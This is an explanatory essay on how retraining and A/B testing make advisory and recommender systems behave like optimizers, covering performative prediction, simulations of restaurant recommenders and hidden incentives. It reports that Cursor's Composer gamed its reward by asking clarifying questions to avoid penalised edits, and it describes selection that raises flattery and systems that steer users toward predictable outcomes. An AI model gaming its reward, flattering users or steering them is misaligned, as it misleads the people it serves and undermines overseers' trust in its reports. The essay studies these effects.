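# How Deployed Advisory Systems Become Optimizers Through Their Feedback Loops

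## What advisory systems, optimizers and feedback loops are

An advisory system is software that makes suggestions, ranks options or answers questions, and leaves the decision to a person. Video feeds, online shops, navigation apps and chat assistants work this way at least part of the time. A restaurant app, for example, ranks nearby places, and the user picks one or ignores the list and goes to their usual place.

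The companies behind such systems usually record what people do with the advice, retrain the software on those records, and keep the new versions that raise a chosen metric. This creates a feedback loop, in which advice changes behaviour and the recorded behaviour shapes later advice. A printed restaurant guide also changes where its readers eat, but it has no such loop because their choices don't alter the printed text.

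An optimizer is a process that searches among options for those that score higher on some measure. Sorting forty restaurants by predicted appeal is a small search, and a training run that adjusts millions of numbers until predictions improve is a large one. A product team also searches when it tries ten versions of an app and ships the one people open most often. Better suggestions raise the score, but sometimes a change in the people who receive the suggestions, or in the town around them, raises it too. Steering means raising the score through such a change instead of by giving better advice.

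### One turn of the loop

Suppose Maria opens the restaurant app on a Friday. The app's model, the trained part of its software, is a long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them with facts about Maria and each restaurant to produce a score. The software computes the scores and shows her the top twenty restaurants, and Maria decides where to eat. The software then logs what it showed, what she tapped, whether she booked and, if she shares her location, whether she turned up.

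The log has no entry for whether the dinner did her any good. Somebody at the company therefore has to choose a substitute measure, and every later stage of the system depends on that choice. The usual choice is an engagement metric, a measure of use such as clicks, bookings, return visits or thumbs-up ratings.

Next comes retraining, which software carries out. In the plainest version, a training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its scores match the visits in the log. The alternative is reinforcement learning: the developers define a number, the reward, for each thing the system does, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones rarer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an unusually clear example from Cursor, a program for writing code. Its Tab feature guesses a programmer's next edit, which the programmer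 can accept with one key. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25 and is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Nobody has to program a rule about staying quiet when unsure. Training against the reward produces one. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and takes the size of the suggestion into account.)

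Before releasing the retrained model to everyone, the company usually runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. If half of the restaurant app's users get the new ranking and book 2% more tables than the other half, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, then the new ranking caused the difference, though the test doesn't show why. After someone approves the release, the log starts recording responses to the new version, and the next turn of the loop begins.

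One turn of a feedback loop can take only hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a turn of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In that time, Cursor collects user responses, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it. Makers of chat assistants have also invested in tools for such loops. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (OpenAI, 2025) lists "fast iteration" among the things ChatGPT's growth requires, and Statsig, the company OpenAI was buying, sells tools for A/B testing (Bowden, 2025, *OpenAI Acquires Statsig, Names Its Founder CTO of Applications*).

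Engineers have traditionally thought up the changes to a model, written the code and set up the tests. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at YouTube, agents running on Google's Gemini models now do most of this work. They propose changes, train the candidates, rank them, assign live traffic to the best and shut down the losing experiments. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten under the human workflow. One of their successful changes was a new reward formula that added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site, so software now helps choose what to reward. People still set the top-level business metrics and the guardrails.

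### Where the optimizing happens

Someone who complains that an app "optimizes for engagement" could mean the model, the training algorithm or the company's release process. Each searches over different options and takes different consequences into account.

To answer Maria, the model only scores restaurants for one evening and sorts them. Nothing in the calculation represents what she will want next month. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally, using an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because the search for a working design was done by the person who designed it. A restaurant ranker barely meets this definition. Training can in principle produce a model that runs a substantial search of its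 own, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. A chat assistant that works through a plan before answering is a likelier candidate than a ranker like Maria's.

The training algorithm searches over values for the model's parameters, and the reward determines which effects count in that search. An effect on Maria's habits in March counts if the reward adds up bookings over several months, but not if the reward covers only one evening's booking.

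The release process searches over whole versions, scoring each by whatever the A/B test measured during the weeks it ran. Wang and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is training, which minimizes error on an engineered proxy for user satisfaction. The outer problem is choosing the configuration, including the proxy, that maximizes live business metrics. An effect absent from every training reward can therefore still determine which version survives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call a way of raising the score a hidden incentive as long as the learning method does not discover it. They warn that an outer loop, the slower process that selects among trained versions, can make it discoverable.

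The company behind the restaurant app might test three rankings that differ only by accident, one of which lists more chain restaurants. If chain customers come back to the app on a steadier schedule, that ranking wins on return visits, and the company ships it and bases the next batch of variants on it. After twenty rounds, Maria and her neighbours eat at chains far more than they used to and return visits are up, but the shipped model is still a fixed formula that doesn't represent habit anywhere. Still, the company would be running a different formula if chain diners had come back less often. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produces some organisms, such as plants, that are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that selection has kept.

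A system is agent-like when its behaviour would change if its outputs affected the score differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal causal test for agency on this idea, and its example is a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. By the same reasoning, Maria's app on a given Friday is not agent-like, but the app together with its stream of updates may well be.

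Composer is a real case, although it goes beyond advice because it edits code itself. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Over successive updates, the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if this had gone unchecked. Questions scored better than failed edits, so training made questions more common. That is enough to explain the change, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model recognized it would escape punishment. The developers spotted the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward. The model gained reward through a gap in the scoring rule, without needing any change in the programmers, so this was reward gaming rather than steering.

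### The argument over tools and agents

People were already disputing in 2012 whether software that only advises is safer than software that acts. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written that year by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a charity that worried mainly that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue the wrong goal and wipe them out. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked "tool AI". An agent calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a data set, and then executes that action. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result instead. In his example, Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, the driver is free to discard it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone.

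Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its existing data set as fixed and can display a proposal for collecting more. Others expected that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rivals. Karnofsky answered that even if so, the remedy would be security measures against reckless programmers, since people in that much of a hurry would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory of safe goals.

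Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools tend to become agents, for two reasons. The first is economic, since human review is slow and people mostly want results rather than advice. If human oversight takes up half the time of a trading decision, no improvement in the algorithm can make trading more than twice as fast. The second is that agency makes a system more intelligent. Software that can choose which data to collect and how to use its computation learns more than software given fixed data, and an agent can always limit itself to giving advice when acting would not help.

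Most of the tool-agent debate concerns makers deciding to replace a tool with an agent. Nobody makes that decision in the restaurant app, which keeps showing lists for Maria to choose from. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics associated with greater agency: underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (acting without human mediation), goal-directedness (acting as if trained toward a measurable objective) and long-term planning. The tool-agent debate is largely about directness of impact. A feedback loop can make a system more goal-directed without making its impact more direct.

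Karnofsky's argument holds up well for a single calculation on a fixed data set. It does not cover a data set that earlier displays helped to create, or a display that was kept because users responded to it. The frozen app has no motive to mislead Maria, but selection can produce misleading displays without one. Besides a list, his tool would have shown the likely consequences of the suggestion and the alternatives that scored well, which would make some kinds of steering easier to catch. Few recommendation apps show anything like this.

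Branwen argues in a footnote that Google Maps has become a "secret agent", whatever its designers intended, because it is "doubtless" under constant A/B testing for maximum usage and draws on data from drivers whose routes it has changed. The argument is plausible, but the footnote gives no evidence of what Google tests or what the tests select for. Pressure to increase usage also doesn't necessarily create pressure to steer, because a navigation app can gain users by being right about the traffic.

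### Drift, steering and improvement

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a piece of arithmetic that separates two ways for a new model to do well. Here "loss" means prediction error, and lower is better:

loss after release = loss on today's data + (loss on the data the release brings about − loss on today's data)

Suppose a new ranking misjudges 30 of every 100 visits in the existing log, but only 22 of every 100 once it is live. The system reaches the error rate of 30 by learning from past visits. The further drop of 8 comes from the ranking changing where people go. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first mechanism learning and the second steering. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction applies to objectives in general, so it would also apply if the system were measured by bookings instead of errors.

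Their "steering" includes more than the kind that replaces good advice. The 8 might come from diners whose tastes have narrowed, or equally from diners who followed sound suggestions and so came to match the model's predictions. The change doesn't always help the score. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it, which makes the prediction wrong. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs, and they stress that such shifts are often welcome. When a collision alarm works, for instance, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

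A system drifts when its behaviour changes gradually across updates in a way nobody specified. It can drift without improving its score. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated restaurant recommenders in four US metropolitan areas, using the GPS-recorded schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each. Every week for about three years, they retrained the recommender on the previous four months of visits, including those it had prompted. By the end, between 21% and 71% of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the algorithm and the city. When they trained the recommender only once, at the start, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the loss in every city and under every algorithm.

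No step in that simulation rewards leaving restaurants empty. A place that goes four months without a visit drops out of the data, the recommender stops listing it, and it gets no more visits from people who follow the list. Retraining also raised income segregation among diners under an algorithm that sends people back to their own favourites, but lowered it under two that draw on other people's visits, which would be unlikely if the algorithms shared a hidden goal. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because residents in the main setting follow the app on every food trip, and a venue without simulated visitors may have many real ones. Changing the ranking reduced the drift in Boston, where a bonus for less-visited venues, with a weight of 35–55% in each venue's score, cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75%, with a loss of at most 15% in accuracy on past visits.

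Feedback loops can also work as their designers hoped. The Tab model trained with the reward scheme above makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and have fewer to reject. In A/B tests of Composer, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The first result is decent evidence of better help, because users had to keep the edits. The fall in complaints is weaker evidence, since people also stop complaining when they give up.

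## Retraining on data the system helped to create

Textbook machine learning theory assumes that training data come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. Cursor's logs and the simulated diners' visits break this assumption, since each new model learns from behaviour that its predecessor influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses what happens without the assumption. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's opening example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the bank counts the prediction as correct when it next trains the model.

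### Where retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the numbers that make up a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. This distribution depends on the model, whereas the textbook theory assumes one distribution for all models. Repeated retraining means fitting a model to the current data, releasing it, collecting the resulting data and fitting again. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it already has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its use. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from its own use.

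Suppose Maria's restaurant app shows a forecast of how many of its users will eat at a certain noodle bar on Friday. The model is a single number, θ. If the app forecasts zero, ten people come anyway. Each forecast diner brings in half a real one, because people like a lively room, so turnout averages 10 + 0.5θ. A lively bar also gets a steadier crowd, and the variance, which measures how widely turnout scatters around its average, is 40 − θ. With squared error as the loss, the average loss after release is the squared gap between turnout and forecast, plus the variance:

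(10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + (40 − θ)

| Forecast θ | Average turnout | Variance | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 31.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 22.5 | 24.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 | 21 | 18 | 19 |

Retraining begins with a forecast of 0. Ten people come on average, so the next model forecasts 10. With that forecast, 15 come on average, so the next model forecasts 15, and the one after that forecasts 17.5. The forecasts keep rising toward 20, where the forecast equals the average turnout. This is the stable point, and its loss is 20.

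A learner that accounts for its own influence would minimize the whole formula. The formula's slope is 0.5θ − 11, which is zero at the performative optimum, θ = 22. On average 21 people come, so the forecast is one too high. This error adds 1 to the loss, but the higher forecast lowers the variance by 2, so the total loss falls to 19.

The move from 0 to 20 is drift, because each retraining only corrected the last forecast and nobody asked the system to make the bar busier. The move from 20 to 22 is steering, because the forecast became less informative while its score improved.

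Ordinary retraining doesn't find the forecast of 22, because it fits the average of the log and ignores the variance. Someone who tested 22 on the log collected under a forecast of 20 would measure a loss of 2² + 20 = 24 and reject it. In the arithmetic of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the loss after release is 19 = 24 + (19 − 24), so the whole advantage comes from the change in the data after release. A live comparison of versions could detect that advantage, and it is the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warn about. Drift can still affect the world more than steering does. Here drift doubled the bar's turnout from 10 to 20, and steering added one more diner.

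### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model. The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have, and a high value means one model is clearly the best fit to the data. The smoothness, β, is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. The noodle bar's sensitivity is about 0.5, and its distance from the stable point of 20 halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

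If each forecast diner brought in one and a half real ones, the forecasts would rise from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep rising until the room was full. Retraining can also fail to settle when predictions push outcomes in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A bar would behave this way if everyone avoided it when the app forecast a crowd, and a road can do the same when drivers avoid forecast congestion.

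More recent theory covers some of these cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability, however the data respond to the model. An online algorithm updates as data arrive, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Regret is sublinear if its average per round shrinks towards zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm for convex losses that works even if the data change abruptly. The stable result may be a mixture, which is a random choice among several models. In the example that flips between 1 and 0, an even mixture of "one half" and "just under one half" is nearly stable, because the outcomes then split evenly and no single prediction does noticeably better.

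Many ordinary learning methods therefore drift to a stable point without searching for a more convenient world. The stable point isn't necessarily a good one, because stability and optimality don't imply each other in general, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. For well-behaved losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. A system with little influence over its data (a small ε) therefore has little room to steer.

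Their proofs also assume that D has no memory, so releasing the same model in March and again in November produces the same data. But people form habits and restaurants close, so a real feedback loop may be unable to return to an earlier state.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

The researcher Abram Demski's 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, is about a machine that answers any question and learns by reducing its prediction error. People at the company that runs it argue over what it will do. One worry is that its answers will shape events, so that several different answers could each come true and the machine has to choose one. Another is that it will favour worlds that are easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a line from the story in which a boot stamps on a human face for ever because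 that is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error." A mathematician in the story objects that the learning algorithm only moves each answer closer to what has been observed, and might just as easily cycle without settling.

Self-fulfilling answers can come from drift alone, as with the noodle bar. A preference for predictable worlds is steering, so it arises only when the learner gets credit for the change in the world.

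*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers see the forecast and then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula the paper chose for their reaction, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The procedure includes no goal of causing or preventing a run, and the final forecast depends on the starting one. The forecast also moves away from 60%, which would be just as correct, because readers' reactions amplify any small departure from it.

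Suppose the AI picks whichever forecast earns the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, a common scoring formula, a correct forecast of a 60% chance of a bank run has an expected score of 0.52, while correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. A correct forecast of a near-certain bank run therefore scores as well as a correct forecast of near-certain calm.

The score-maximizing AI usually wouldn't be quite honest either. The quadratic rule is a proper scoring rule, so honest reporting maximizes the expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast can affect the event, the best-scoring one almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. For yes-or-no questions, one can design scoring rules that make this gap as small as one likes, provided that the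 forecast's influence has a known limit. This is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their toy simulations. But they also show that stable predictions are honest, and that repeated retraining and several other standard procedures lead to honest or nearly honest predictions.

The mathematician in the parable is therefore mostly right about plain retraining. Readers of the story disagreed about whether real training is that plain. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor wouldn't treat itself as special by default, because training fits recorded situations and outcomes, which don't include the forecast it is about to make. Lukas Finnveden replied that if training continues while forecasts affect the data, a model that happens to find self-fulfilling answers will make fewer errors, so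 training will select for it. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen to a model trained only on data it couldn't affect and then frozen. An app in a feedback loop, however, keeps training on data that its forecasts affect.

In his reply to Maxwell, Demski describes a case between drift and steering. A person keeps asking a machine what they will do next, and tends to do whatever it predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the regular patterns, and the patterns that work best as suggestions become the strongest. No part of the learning algorithm searches for self-fulfilling predictions, but the interaction still leads to one, and favours those that work well as suggestions. This seems the most realistic version of the worry for an app like Maria's, since it needs only a user who often follows the advice.

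In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepts that repeated use alone can lead to such a point, and proposes asking the system to forecast what would happen if everybody ignored the forecast. For the noodle bar this gives 10. That is the wrong number of chairs to put out if the app shows users a forecast, but it would let the company see how much of the crowd comes from the forecast.

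Real examples of self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are easy to find, but examples of a prediction system steering the world towards predictability are harder to find. *Real-Life Examples* lists a 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases, which helped trigger the response that kept the number far lower. It also describes a dubious Michigan poll, possibly made up to move a betting market, after which the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Its main example of a prediction system making the world more predictable is states introducing surnames because they wanted to tax and conscript people. The post ends by asking readers for more such examples.

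### Simulated audiences and a Spotify experiment

Researchers had started to simulate the retraining of recommender systems before any of this theory existed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) starts from the fact that a click log reflects both what people like and what the previous system showed them. Algorithmic confounding occurs when developers treat such a log as a record of taste alone. It distorts testing as well as training, because a new recommender scores better on its predecessor's log if the two systems are similar.

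They simulated communities of 100 users over 1,000 rounds, with ten new items in each round. Every user chose one item per round, based on its position in the recommended list and what they knew of its value to them. Each time the recommenders retrained on these choices, the users' behaviour became more alike, without a matching increase in the value they got from the items. The losses were uneven, with more homogenization among users who were getting less value. These results call for caution because the simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, so a recommender could add little information.

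In that simulation, users drift towards the same items even though their tastes never change. Other models let tastes change, which allows preference amplification. A recommender shows people more of what they already prefer, their preference grows stronger, and the next retraining picks up the stronger preference. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Jiang and others in which a perfectly accurate recommender narrows users' interests fastest, while a larger pool of items and some randomness in users' choices slow the narrowing. If Maria eats noodles every Friday, nobody can tell from the log alone whether she has stopped liking tacos or only stopped seeing them.

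Real data on retraining are scarce. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that public data sets usually record users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them, and that researchers don't know how often platforms retrain. Field experiments can at least measure the effect of one round of recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed half of them the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. It showed the other half ten podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening and demographic details.

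Personalized recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The diversity of podcast categories each listener streamed fell by 11.51%, but listeners differed more from one another, and diversity across the whole group rose by 5.96%. Many earlier models and simulations had shown the opposite pattern, with individuals branching out while the audience converged on the same hits. The rise in group diversity also fits poorly with the prediction by Chaney and colleagues that users become more alike.

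However, it doesn't refute them, because the experiment had no feedback loop: Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations before the test and never updated them. The comparison group saw popularity lists, and almost any personalization will make people's listening differ more from one another's than those lists do. The narrowing of each person's listening is also uncertain. Holtz and colleagues measured it only among people who streamed something, and they call the result non-causal because the personalized picks had drawn in many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. Newcomers who try one or two shows will look narrow whatever the algorithm does. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations had a neutral or positive effect on individual diversity but lowered overall diversity. The direction of the effect probably depends on the algorithm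 and on what people would have seen instead.

### Three simulated years of eating out

The restaurant simulation by Weng and colleagues contains the loop, and it compares weekly retraining with a single training run at the start in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Simulated residents keep the dates and durations of their real trips, and only where they eat changes. For each food trip, the simulation draws a search radius from distances that residents really travelled. The algorithm then suggests its 20 highest-ranked venues within that radius, leaving out any that are full for the week. The resident picks one of these, and is more likely to pick a venue with a higher score.

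Besides the share of venues that lose all their simulated visitors, Weng and colleagues measured income segregation. They sorted people into four equal groups by the typical income of their home neighbourhood and calculated how much of each resident's time at venues was spent around each group. The segregation index is 0 for someone who spends equal time around all four groups and 1 for someone who meets only one of them. A resident who spends 40% of that time around one group and 20% around each of the others scores 0.2. Boston's residents scored 0.291 on their real visits. The simulated results for Boston follow.

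| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Unvisited venues, retrained weekly | Unvisited venues, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the resident's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| ItemKNN | similarity to venues the resident has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | visits by the most similar residents | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
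| Markov | where people in general go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

UR-POI was the most accurate algorithm in all four areas, and it left residents 15–21% more segregated than their real visits did. Retraining produced 74–79% of that increase. The algorithm sends people back to their favourite venues, the return visits enter the log, and those venues then rank even higher. In Boston, segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413 for residents of the poorest neighbourhoods, who were already the most segregated. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose all their simulated visitors, and venues in poorer neighbourhoods were somewhat more likely to do so.

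A company that chose among these four algorithms by accuracy would pick the most segregating one every time. This still isn't steering, because the accuracy test uses visits people made before the simulated recommender existed, and an algorithm can't raise its score by changing their behavior. People like familiar places, and an algorithm that exploits this predicts their visits well and also keeps them going back to those places.

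The simulation makes several assumptions that probably enlarge the effects. When Weng and colleagues had Boston's simulated residents follow the app on only 25–75% of food trips rather than all of them, fewer venues lost all their visitors, though the algorithms' ranking by segregation stayed the same. The simulation repeats six months of real schedules to fill three years, so nobody moves house and no restaurant opens. Unlike the simulated app, a real one has a list of businesses and can suggest one that nobody has visited lately, which would weaken the mechanism behind most of the loss.

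The bonus for less-visited venues, which Weng and colleagues call tail-boost, works on top of whichever algorithm a platform already uses:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × bonus

At bonus weights (λ) of 35–55%, tail-boost more than halved the number of unvisited venues in Boston. It also reduced segregation under UR-POI from 21% to 13% above the real level. Segregation fell by 14% under ItemKNN and 4% under UserKNN, and rose by 1% under Markov. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm.

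People may not enjoy being sent to places where they feel out of place, so Weng and colleagues checked how often residents ate at venues where their own income group made up at least half of the people there. These visits became about 8% rarer under ItemKNN and more common under the other three algorithms.

A seemingly gentler alternative, which matched each resident's suggestions to the share of little-known venues in their own history, failed. Its effect on the number of unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7% fall to a 0.9% rise. Most people's histories contain few little-known venues, so the matched lists did too.

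Companies usually compare recommenders by their accuracy on past visits, and tail-boost only lowers that score. A company using this measure would also reject a switch from UR-POI to ItemKNN because it lowers accuracy by 4–5%, even though it reduces both segregation and the number of unvisited venues in all four areas.

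## A/B tests and version selection as a second optimizer

Accuracy on past visits often decides which new versions get a live trial, but the trial measures what people do when they use a version. That is how the noodle bar's forecast of 22 could beat 20, and how chain restaurants could spread through Maria's app although no model was searching for them. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this selection can be.

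### Picking the best of ten, twenty times

Suppose Maria's restaurant app starts adding a sentence to each suggestion, and the product team writes ten wordings. The wordings differ in many ways, including how much they flatter the user. Flattery correlates only weakly (0.2) with the team's metric, return visits, so it accounts for 4% of the variation in return visits. The team tests all ten and ships the one that brings the most people back.

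The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the winner is about 1.54 standard deviations above average on return visits, and a fifth of that carries over to flattery:

0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations per round

For the next round, the team writes ten variations on the winner. Their levels of flattery vary around the winner's, as the first ten did around the original's. At 0.31 standard deviations per round, flattery has risen by about 6 standard deviations after 20 rounds. Fewer than one in a billion wordings from the first round's distribution would be that flattering. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how selecting cows for milk yield will change another trait.

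The result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the team keeps introducing new variation. If the team instead wrote all 200 wordings at the start and picked the best, it would test the same number of wordings, but flattery would rise by only about half a standard deviation.

| Procedure | Rise in flattery per round | Rise after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten variants, no measurement noise | 0.31 | 6.2 |
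| Two variants, no measurement noise | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| Ten variants, noise three times as large as the real differences | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 200 variants in a single round, no measurement noise | 0.55 | (one round only) |

Noise slows the rise but doesn't stop it, because it helps flattering and unflattering wordings equally often. The sum also depends on the correlation staying at 0.2. If users tire of compliments, the correlation falls to zero or turns negative and the rise stops. The unit is the spread among the wordings in one round, so if the writers barely vary the flattery, six units could be too little for Maria to notice.

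### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

The flattery example starts with a trait that already varies and is rewarded. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding selection can make a learner exploit an effect that its own training doesn't account for. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

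Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some readers are harder to predict than others, driving them away would raise accuracy, which creates an incentive to do so. Training on one click at a time hides this incentive because the calculation doesn't connect today's article with next month's readership. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after their readerships have changed may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles repel people, or because simply improving its predictions raises the score more.

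This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender may leave its audience unchanged because the incentive to change it is hidden, or because the recommender is too weak or too briefly trained to exploit that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Their main outer loop was population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the algorithm replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies keep everything the originals have learned, so the procedure resembles a company replacing weak versions of an app with strong ones.

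### The prediction test

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step, and its loss is the sum of its squared errors. Both numbers average zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero.

With σ² = 1, the average losses per step are:

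- Honest prediction (0 and 0): 1 + 1 = 2
- Steering (0 and just over 0.5): 0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25

Steering adds 0.25 to the loss on the second number and removes 1 from the loss on the first, one step later.

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the current step. The previous prediction has already fixed the variance of the first number, so the current prediction can't change it. For the second number, a prediction of ŷ has an average loss of 1 + ŷ². The slope is 2ŷ, so training pushes any positive prediction back towards zero. A positive prediction makes the data easier to predict on the next step, but the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

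Selection doesn't need such a term. Training on random numbers leaves the learners scattered, and some stray above 0.5. Their loss at the end of the interval averages about 1.25 instead of 2, so population-based training copies them more often, along with the habit that lowered their loss. A single comparison is very unreliable because an honest learner's loss on one step has a standard deviation of 2, far more than the 0.75 difference. But the procedure makes many comparisons, so the small advantage accumulates.

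The learners without an outer loop almost always passed, while those under population-based training with large populations often failed. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selection rounds both raised the failure rate. Larger populations contain more outliers to select from, and shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection.

### The dilemma test

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

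| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to count only the current reward, so defection is the intended behaviour here. Cooperation counts as a failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

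REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, learned to defect when it ran without an outer loop. Under population-based training, large populations with short intervals learned to cooperate. This happened even with an interval of one step, where selection never compares totals over time, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so starts from a better position. If one learner in a cooperating population switches to defection, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 on each step while it keeps defecting. The other learners still earn 0, and copies of them soon replace it.

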